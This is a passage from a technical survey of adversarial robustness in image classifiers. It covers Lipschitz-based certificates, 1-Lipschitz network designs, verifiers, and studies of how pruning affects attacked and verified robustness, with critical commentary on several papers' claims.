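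An attack also bounds how much a certificate could be improved. If the certified radius is 0.28 and an attack succeeds at 0.35, the distance to the nearest adversarial example lies between the two. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses attacks in this way to check certificates for networks that classify every pixel of an image. A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a better one might succeed.

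### Why the constant alone cannot rank models

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 multiplies its Lipschitz constant by 1,000. The same logit is still the highest at every input, so the network's decisions and the distance from each input to its nearest adversarial example don't change. The certificate doesn't change either, because the margin also grows by a factor of 1,000.

A model with a smaller constant can therefore be less robust. Suppose model A has a constant of 100 and a typical margin of 20, while model B has a constant of 20 and a typical margin of 1. Their certified radii are 0.14 and 0.035, so model B's radius is four times smaller even though its constant is five times smaller.

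A large upper bound doesn't imply vulnerability, and a small one guarantees robustness only if the margin is large enough. *The robust way to stack and bag* (2022) repeats a common summary that omits the condition on the margin. Dividing the logits by 1,000 makes the bound small, but it shrinks the margin by the same factor and leaves the model no more robust. For the same reason, the published constants for dense and pruned ResNet18s in the previous section would not rank those models by robustness even if they were exact.

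### The ratio of margin to local constant

A fairer comparison divides the margin at each input by the Lipschitz constant of $g$ in a neighbourhood of that input. Scaling the logits no longer matters. Nor does adding the same function to every logit, which could change the logits' constant enormously without affecting any decision. What the ratio means depends on where the constant comes from:

| Constant of $g$ within distance $R$ of the input | What the ratio gives |
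|---|---|
| A proven upper bound | A certified radius, up to a maximum of $R$ |
| The largest gradient norm at sampled points | An estimate that may be above or below the true robust radius |
| The gradient norm at the input itself | A rough estimate that treats the network as linear |

CLEVER belongs between the first two rows, since it extrapolates from sampled gradient norms but doesn't prove a bound. The estimate in the third row can be far off. In the example with a margin of 7 at $x=2$, it gives a distance of 14, although the prediction changes at a distance of 5. Gradient masking makes both estimates far too large.

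To compare two models, you could report the median ratio over test images that both classify correctly, along with each model's accuracy. Leaving out misclassified images matters because a confidently wrong prediction also has a large ratio. The norm, pixel units and $R$ must be the same for both models.

Even with exact local constants, the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant depends on the score function as well as the decisions. Suppose the sign of the score $g(x)=x$ decides between two classes. At $x=2$ the margin is 2 and the slope is 1, so the certified radius is 2, the exact distance to the boundary. The score $x^3$ gives the same decisions everywhere, but its slope grows with $|x|$. At $x=2$ its margin is 8, and the best local certificate is only about 0.45. A model with a lower ratio may therefore just have a score function that gives smaller certificates, so it is useful to measure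 both models' robustness with attacks as well.

### The dispute over Lipschitz bounds as a defence

If a small constant and a large margin guarantee robustness, one can try to train networks that have both. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) argued that the available methods for bounding the constant prevented this.

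Huster and colleagues did not object to Lipschitz constants as such. They proved that if differently labelled examples are always more than $c$ apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of $2/c$ classifies all of them correctly and keeps each prediction for any change smaller than $c/2$. The function has a peak or a trough at each example and slopes back to zero at a distance of $c/2$. In CIFAR-10, 95% of the images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, so a classifier could in principle keep its predictions on them for changes of up to about 2.29. Huster and colleagues admit that this function would probably do badly on new images.

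They objected to the product bound. Measuring distances with the infinity norm, they proved a limit on how much a ReLU network with a product bound of $k$ can bend. Along any straight line scaled to unit speed, the absolute changes in the network's slope plus the absolute slopes at the two ends add up to at most $2k$. For $|x|$ the total is $2+1+1=4$, so any ReLU network that computes $|x|$ has a product bound of at least 2, even though the true constant is 1. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and $-1$ and ten turns also has a constant of 1, but needs a product bound of at least 11. Training a network to keep this bound small therefore rules out functions that would have been safe.

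Their extension of this limit to Euclidean distance is wrong as stated. It relies on the claim that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its infinity norm, but the column $(1,1)^\top$ has a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$ and an infinity norm of 1. Even if the claim were true, the limit would not follow, because more networks would satisfy the Euclidean bound than satisfy the original bound.

The experiments support the practical concern. On handwritten digits, strengthening the penalty on the product bound increased the certified radii at first, but strengthening it further reduced accuracy without improving the certificates. This happened on the training data too, which suggests that the networks were underfitting. Adding layers helped little.

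Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, quote Huster and colleagues as an example of a misconception. They use the scaling argument in reverse. Dividing a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network (one whose constant is at most 1) that makes exactly the same decisions, so restricting a classifier to a constant of 1 does not, in principle, reduce the accuracy it can achieve. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which is possible only if the network can represent a very complicated decision boundary.

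They blame the loss function for the poor accuracy that others had observed. With two classes, a correct example with score $s$ has a cross-entropy loss of $\ln(1+e^{-\tau s})$, where the temperature $\tau$ is usually 1. A 1-Lipschitz network can't raise $s$ without limit. At $s=0.34$ and $\tau=1$ the loss is 0.54, not far below the 0.69 for a random guess, so much of the training still goes toward enlarging the margins of examples that are already correct. At $\tau=100$ the same score gives a loss of practically zero, and the loss comes mainly from the mistakes. With a suitable temperature, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lower temperatures gave larger certificates and lower accuracy.

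The two papers contradict each other less than the quotation suggests. Dividing a network by its constant doesn't change its adversarial examples, so this argument answers an objection about accuracy, while Huster and colleagues were mainly concerned with the size of the certificates. A change of architecture does address that concern. Béthune and colleagues replace ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts its inputs in pairs. Given $x$ and $-x$, it outputs $|x|$ and $-|x|$, and the next layer selects the first. Both weight matrices have an infinity norm of 1, so the product bound for $|x|$ is now exact.

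Huster and colleagues had called for networks that can represent any function with a given Lipschitz constant and have a tight bound on that constant. According to Brau and colleagues, GroupSort networks and certain residual ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Whether this holds for several outputs is still unknown. Such a result also doesn't show how easily training finds a good function.

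### Where 1-Lipschitz networks stand

Most current designs use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weight matrices. These matrices stretch no vector by more than a factor of 1, which keeps the product bound at 1, and they don't shrink the signal much. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) update the matrices within the set of orthogonal matrices and mix neighbouring pixels by shifting parts of the image, which allowed them to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

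The standard measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. For a 1-Lipschitz network and a radius of 0.14, this requires a margin of at least 0.2. Hu and colleagues report these percentages:

| Dataset and parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
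| CIFAR-10, 512 million, with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 512 million, with generated images | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |

Such networks can now be accurate on CIFAR-10. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports over 90% accuracy with fewer than 3 million parameters. But a version trained for robustness had 74% accuracy and 64.3% certified accuracy, so there is still a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

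The radii are also small. A change of length 0.14, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each colour value by about 0.65 on a scale of 0 to 255. The largest radius in the table is less than a fifth of the 2.29 that Huster and colleagues showed to be possible for most images in the dataset. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) attributes the small margins to the limited capacity of Lipschitz networks. Hu and colleagues' gains from larger models fit this explanation, though on CIFAR they needed generated training images to keep the certified accuracy rising.

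ImageNet is still difficult. The largest LipNeXt model had 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14, slightly above the 40.7% certified accuracy of the best earlier network, which was trained with generated images. A LipNeXt model trained for a radius of 1 had 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier design.

A Euclidean certificate may offer little protection against changes measured in another norm. BRONet, the network from the paper on block reflector layers, certifies 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images at a Euclidean radius of 0.14. When attackers could change every colour value by up to 8 brightness steps, its accuracy fell to 21.0%. Networks trained for that kind of change had a certified accuracy of about 35%, although their accuracy on unaltered images was only around 50%.

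Depth causes another problem. Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025) show in *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications* that for two common layer types, the output of a deep network decays towards zero at initialization. Low-precision arithmetic, which LipNeXt uses to save computation, also makes it harder to be sure that the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

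## Measured robustness of dense and pruned models

One can also measure robustness without a Lipschitz constant. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the robust radius (the distance within which the prediction stays the same), and a proof from a verifier gives a lower limit.

The same reasoning applies to a set of images at a fixed radius. Suppose attacks change the predictions for 30 of 100 images and a verifier proves that 50 others are robust. The number of robust images is then between 50 and 70, because 20 images remain undecided.

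### How attacks and verifiers work

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in a direction that increases the loss and brings it back whenever it leaves the allowed neighbourhood. With too few steps or a badly chosen step size, PGD can miss adversarial examples and so overestimate robustness. AutoAttack reduces this risk by running four attacks, including a version of PGD that sets its own step size. Minimum-norm attacks instead search for the closest adversarial example to each image, so a single run shows how robust accuracy falls as the neighbourhood's radius grows.

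A verifier has to prove that the predicted class scores higher than every other class throughout a neighbourhood. If a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative there, the ReLU is stable and the verifier can treat it as linear. For an unstable ReLU, modern verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN start with linear bounds, as in bound propagation, and consider the active and inactive cases separately if those bounds are too weak.

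Suppose the lead is $0.4+r(2x)-r(x)$ for inputs between −1 and 1, where $r$ is the ReLU. The lead never falls below 0.4, but both ReLUs are unstable. The best lines are $x/2$, which lies below $r(2x)$, and $(x+1)/2$, which lies above $r(x)$. They give a lower bound of

$$0.4+\frac x2-\frac{x+1}2=-0.1 ,$$

which proves nothing. Splitting the problem at $x=0$ makes both ReLUs stable in each half and proves that the lead is at least 0.4.

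Pruning the second neuron leaves $0.4+r(2x)$. The verifier can now prove the result without splitting, because a ReLU is never negative. The smallest lead is still 0.4, so pruning makes the proof easier but doesn't make the prediction safer.

Splitting can take a very long time, so verifiers run with a time limit. A timeout leaves the question open and isn't evidence that the network is vulnerable.

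### Verified robustness after pruning

*Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) separates any change pruning makes to a network's true robustness from any change in how close the verifier gets to that robustness in the available time.

They illustrate the second effect with interval bounds. If input $i$ of a layer can vary by up to $r_i$ in either direction, the outputs can vary by up to $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Deleting a weight never widens these ranges. For the matrix $A$ from the section on pruning, with rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, deleting the −1 halves the second output's range, even though the spectral norm rises from 1.41 to 1.62.

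However, deletion also shifts the ranges, which can make a neuron unstable. If $x_1$ lies between −1 and 1 and $x_2$ between 2 and 3, then $x_1-x_2$ is always negative and its ReLU is stable. Without $x_2$, the ReLU's input can have either sign.

Li and colleagues report that pruning raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 24.5% for networks with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. They also report a gain of up to 8.2%, but the abstract gives this figure for standard training and the introduction gives it for certified training, which optimizes the bounds that a verifier can prove. Some of their pruned networks matched the dense model in both ordinary and certified accuracy.

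Their pruning method penalizes unstable neurons and outperformed the existing methods they tested. This supports their view that neuron stability matters for verification. But higher certified accuracy doesn't show how much of the gain came from greater robustness and how much from easier proofs.

In *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, Le and Cao (2026) studied how the result depends on sparsity. They trained ten small residual networks (ResNet4) with different seeds on MNIST handwritten digits, and ten more to recognize frost in images of the Martian surface. Then they removed the smallest 10% to 80% of the convolutional weights and retrained the networks. They stopped training each model when it reached a fixed test accuracy, 99.4% for digits and 84% for frost, so accuracy hardly differed between sparsities.

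For each network, they ran alpha-beta-CROWN on the first 100 inputs of the dataset, with a limit of five minutes per input. The table shows the average number of inputs the verifier verified and the standard deviation across the ten networks. Each radius is the largest change allowed in any pixel.

| Sparsity | Digits, 0.006 | Digits, 0.008 | Mars, 0.0003 | Mars, 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.6 ± 22.3 | 22.3 ± 20.5 | 77.3 ± 6.0 | 39.1 ± 11.8 |
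| 20% | 75.0 ± 19.5 | 11.8 ± 13.1 | 77.6 ± 7.4 | 36.5 ± 12.8 |
| 40% | 84.4 ± 13.5 | 25.1 ± 24.8 | 79.8 ± 3.6 | 35.6 ± 14.8 |
| 50% | 84.5 ± 13.2 | 19.7 ± 21.2 | 78.5 ± 3.9 | 33.9 ± 15.1 |
| 60% | 75.5 ± 18.6 | 15.5 ± 17.4 | 80.1 ± 4.7 | 38.9 ± 13.0 |
| 70% | 65.9 ± 20.3 | 10.8 ± 14.0 | 82.1 ± 2.1 | 39.1 ± 8.5 |
| 80% | 51.2 ± 16.8 | 2.1 ± 4.3 | 81.4 ± 4.2 | 37.9 ± 9.7 |

Le and Cao conclude that the best sparsity is 40–50% for digits and 70–80% for Mars. In their abstract, they say the benefit on Mars extends to 90% sparsity, but their tables stop at 80%.

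The evidence for an optimum on digits is weak. At a radius of 0.006, networks at 50% sparsity have only 2.9 more verified inputs than dense ones. If the two groups are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 8. The drop of 30.4 at 80% sparsity is much clearer, with a standard error of about 9. On Mars, the gain of 4.8 at 70% sparsity is 2.4 times its standard error, but it is the largest gain among eight sparsities and disappears at the largest radius.

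The Mars radii are also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0003 is less than a tenth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

Le and Cao don't separate timeouts from inputs for which the verifier found an adversarial example. Most of the failures on digits were probably timeouts. In experiments from 2018 that the next part describes, a dense convolutional network classified 79% of handwritten digits correctly after a simple attack with a radius of 0.1, more than 12 times the largest radius in the table. The comparison is rough, because the network was different and the attack was weak, but it suggests that the counts depend heavily on how hard the networks are to verify. Attacking the unverified inputs would help show how many of them have adversarial examples.

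### Early experiments with attacks

In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed a third of the remaining weights and retrained the network. Moderate sparsity made nonlinear networks more robust to the attacks tested, but very high sparsity made them less robust, sometimes before accuracy on unaltered images fell.

They also ran two attacks on two digit classifiers that other researchers had pruned, and on the dense versions. The first attack takes a single step and changes each pixel by 0.1. The second, DeepFool, searches for an adversarial example close to the original image in Euclidean distance.

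| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy after single-step attack | Average distance found by DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The pruned LeNet-300-100 is more robust than the dense one by the first measure but less robust by the second, so no estimate that gives each network a single number could rank the two correctly on both.

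Guo and colleagues explain the benefit of moderate sparsity with a theorem about the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between two logits. If pruning deletes weights at random, an upper bound on the average of this constant falls as sparsity rises. But in their experiments they deleted the smallest weights and retrained the rest, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't address the margin. Deleting every weight would reduce the constant to zero, but the margin would no longer depend on the image.

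*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) makes a similar argument for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards. It claims to prove that pruning alone can only improve certified robustness, although training afterwards can enlarge the weights and reverse the gain. Such a result can hold for bounds that use only the absolute values of the weights, but not for the true Lipschitz constant or the spectral product bound, because deleting a weight can increase both.

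The experiments used three simulated robots. For the hopper robot, robustness rose until about 40% of the weights had been pruned. For walker2d, it rose at first but collapsed once more than 50% had been pruned. The paper reports that the gains depended on the attack, and attributes this to the difference between global and local robustness. Pruning may reduce a global bound and still leave the controller vulnerable at particular inputs.

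Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, removed whole filters and layers from convolutional networks. They report that the pruned networks were more robust to several attacks, even though training used only natural images. They attribute the gain to lower capacity and regularization, which make the pruned networks less able to fit accidental details of the training data.

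### Stronger attacks on pruned networks

*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveys 26 pruning methods designed to preserve robustness and retests those with usable code, running AutoAttack on the whole test set. The table below gives robust accuracy in percent for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 when an attack can change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The dense column is for the adversarially trained network from which each method starts.

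| Method | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.5 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.5 |
| HYDRA | 46.9 | 43.3 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| RADMM | 44.4 | 43.7 | 42.6 | 37.2 |
| MAD | 43.5 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 29.3 |
| FlyingBird | | 46.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 |
| Smallest weights first | | 39.7 | 37.6 | 30.0 |
| Smallest weights first, with LAMP | | 42.2 | 39.9 | 37.0 |

FlyingBird prunes during training, so it has no dense starting network. The other four methods do start from one, and pruning reduced robust accuracy in all of them, though not on every dataset. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the robust accuracy of HARP's ResNet18 rose from 42.1% to 45.4% at 90% sparsity, then fell to 34.4% at 99%.

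How a method distributes sparsity over the layers seems to matter a lot. HARP and FlyingBird, which both optimize this distribution, are the only methods in the benchmark that stay above 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10. LAMP chooses a sparsity for each layer from the weights alone, without extra training. It raised the robust accuracy of plain magnitude pruning by 7 points at 99% sparsity. With LAMP, magnitude pruning also did better than the more complicated MAD, although Piras and colleagues had trouble reproducing MAD's published results.

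Piras and colleagues also compared their benchmark's AutoAttack results with the accuracies that earlier papers had reported under PGD at the same or similar sparsities. The earlier accuracies were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher. This gap is larger than many of the differences between methods, so rankings based on weak attacks may be wrong.

The ranking also depends on the radius. Piras and colleagues tested HARP, FlyingBird and HYDRA with a minimum-norm attack and found that HARP was usually the most robust to small changes and HYDRA to large ones. FlyingBird led only in a narrow range around the standard radius of 8/255.

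### Does a high condition number make pruned networks fragile?

Guo and colleagues found that robustness rises and then falls as sparsity increases. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* attributes the fall to the high condition numbers of heavily pruned weight matrices, which eventually outweigh the benefit of a lower Lipschitz bound.

The theoretical support for this explanation is weak. The paper's main theorem states that

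$$\frac{L}{2\,\|W\|}\le\kappa(W),$$

where $L$ is the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between two logits and $\kappa$ is the condition number. The proof treats the network as a single matrix $W$. For a single matrix, $L$ is at most $2\|W\|$, so the left side is at most 1. A condition number is always at least 1. The inequality therefore holds for every matrix, dense or pruned, and doesn't show that sparsity increases the condition number.

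A high condition number also doesn't necessarily make a network less robust. Suppose a first-layer neuron is off for every possible input and stays off after pruning removes all its incoming weights. If the layer has at least as many inputs as neurons, the resulting row of zeros in the weight matrix makes the condition number infinite, but the network still computes the same function.

The experiments show that the paper's training method works. It adds a penalty to adversarial training and prunes the weights that matter least for the loss on adversarial examples. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with and without the penalty.

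| Sparsity | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| 95% | 45.6% | 53.5% |

The penalty helps more at the higher sparsity, as the explanation predicts. But the gain could come from smaller weights or from some other effect on training, rather than from better conditioning. The penalty is the sum of $\log(\tau+\|W\|_F^2)$ over the layers, where $\|W\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm and $\tau$ is a tiny constant, so halving all the weights reduces it without changing any condition number. Isolating the effect of conditioning would require changing the condition number while keeping the Frobenius norm fixed.

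### Compressible networks and sensitive directions

Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, come closer to such a test. They study networks that are easy to compress because a few neurons or singular values dominate each layer. Such a network can be vulnerable to adversarial attacks even before pruning.

For example, a matrix whose 100 singular values all equal 1 has a Frobenius norm of 10 and a spectral norm of 1. A matrix with the same Frobenius norm but only one nonzero singular value has a spectral norm of 10. This second matrix is very easy to compress, but it stretches one direction ten times as much as the first matrix does.

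In their first experiment, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 400 neurons on handwritten digits. They used a penalty to push the first weight matrix toward stretching inputs mainly in a few directions, and rescaled the matrix at every training step to keep its Frobenius norm fixed. Stronger penalties made the networks easier to prune but sharply reduced their accuracy under attack. The attacks also aligned more closely with the directions that the matrix stretched most, which is direct evidence for the proposed mechanism.

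They found the same decline in larger networks on CIFAR-10, including ResNet18, and on two other image datasets. For ResNet18, instead of fixing the Frobenius norm, they used a penalty that doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights. Adversarial training made all the networks more robust, but the compressible ones were still less robust than the others.

This is the best attempt among these studies to isolate a cause, because it separates how the weights are arranged from how large they are. But it doesn't show that pruning an ordinary network makes it less robust, since pruning usually changes both. With a standard penalty that also shrinks the weights, Barsbey and colleagues saw robustness rise slightly when the penalty was weak and fall when it was stronger. The net effect can therefore be a gain or a loss, which may help reconcile their results with those of Jordao and Pedrini.

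Deleting individual weights can protect a network against attacks measured by the largest change in any pixel, even though concentrating the weights in a few neurons makes it more vulnerable to them. For example, suppose a neuron's incoming weights have a Euclidean length of 1. If there are 100 equal weights, each is 0.1, and changing every input by 0.01 can change their weighted sum by 0.1. If only one weight is nonzero, the same attack can change the sum by only 0.01. In experiments on digits, a penalty that encouraged individual weights to be zero offset the harm from dominant neurons, but not the harm from dominant singular values under Euclidean attacks.

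### Do Lipschitz estimates rank the models correctly?

Most of these studies can't answer this question. Le and Cao measure robustness without estimating a Lipschitz constant, as does the benchmark by Piras and colleagues. Li and colleagues explain their results through unstable neurons, and *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* compares robust accuracies with condition numbers. Guo and colleagues also computed CLEVER scores for their digit classifiers, but a CLEVER score is the margin divided by an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. Even if the scores matched the attack results perfectly, this wouldn't show that the constant alone ranks the models correctly.

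Barsbey and colleagues compared a Lipschitz bound with measured robustness on the same models. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 300 neurons to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and varied the networks' compressibility by restricting the rank of the weight matrices. Their upper bound, which is similar to SeqLip but looser, correlated closely with how much an attack increased the loss across these networks, although the bound on this increase was about ten times too high.

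That result is encouraging, but part of the correlation may come from the size of the logits. Scaling up the logits raises the Lipschitz bound and changes the loss, but doesn't affect which attacks succeed. If an attack on an image lowers the score of the correct class from 2 to −1, the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.13 to 1.31. If all the scores were ten times as large, the same attack would raise the loss from almost 0 to 10. Comparing the bound with robust accuracy or with the distance to the nearest adversarial example would avoid this problem.

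They also attacked 1,000 test images and divided the change in the last hidden layer by the change in the input. The largest quotient is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant up to that layer. It rose and fell with the average quotient, so in these networks it was a good guide to typical sensitivity. But measuring at the last hidden layer doesn't account for the margin, and the networks differed in rank instead of being dense and pruned versions of one model.

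Ayle and colleagues published Lipschitz values for one dense and three pruned ResNet18s, but these can't settle the question either, because it isn't clear what kind of bound they are. Four models would also be a very small test, since a useless estimate would put them in the right order by chance one time in 24.

A better test would use about 20 pairs of dense and pruned networks with similar accuracy. It would measure each network's median distance to an adversarial example, using a strong minimum-norm attack, and check whether the Lipschitz estimate correctly predicts which network in each pair is more robust. If the pairs are independent, an estimate with no predictive value would be right for at least 15 of the 20 only about 2% of the time. The test should try both the estimate alone and the margin divided by the estimate. The estimate should also predict robustness better than simpler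 measures such as sparsity or the margin itself, since otherwise there would be little reason to compute it.
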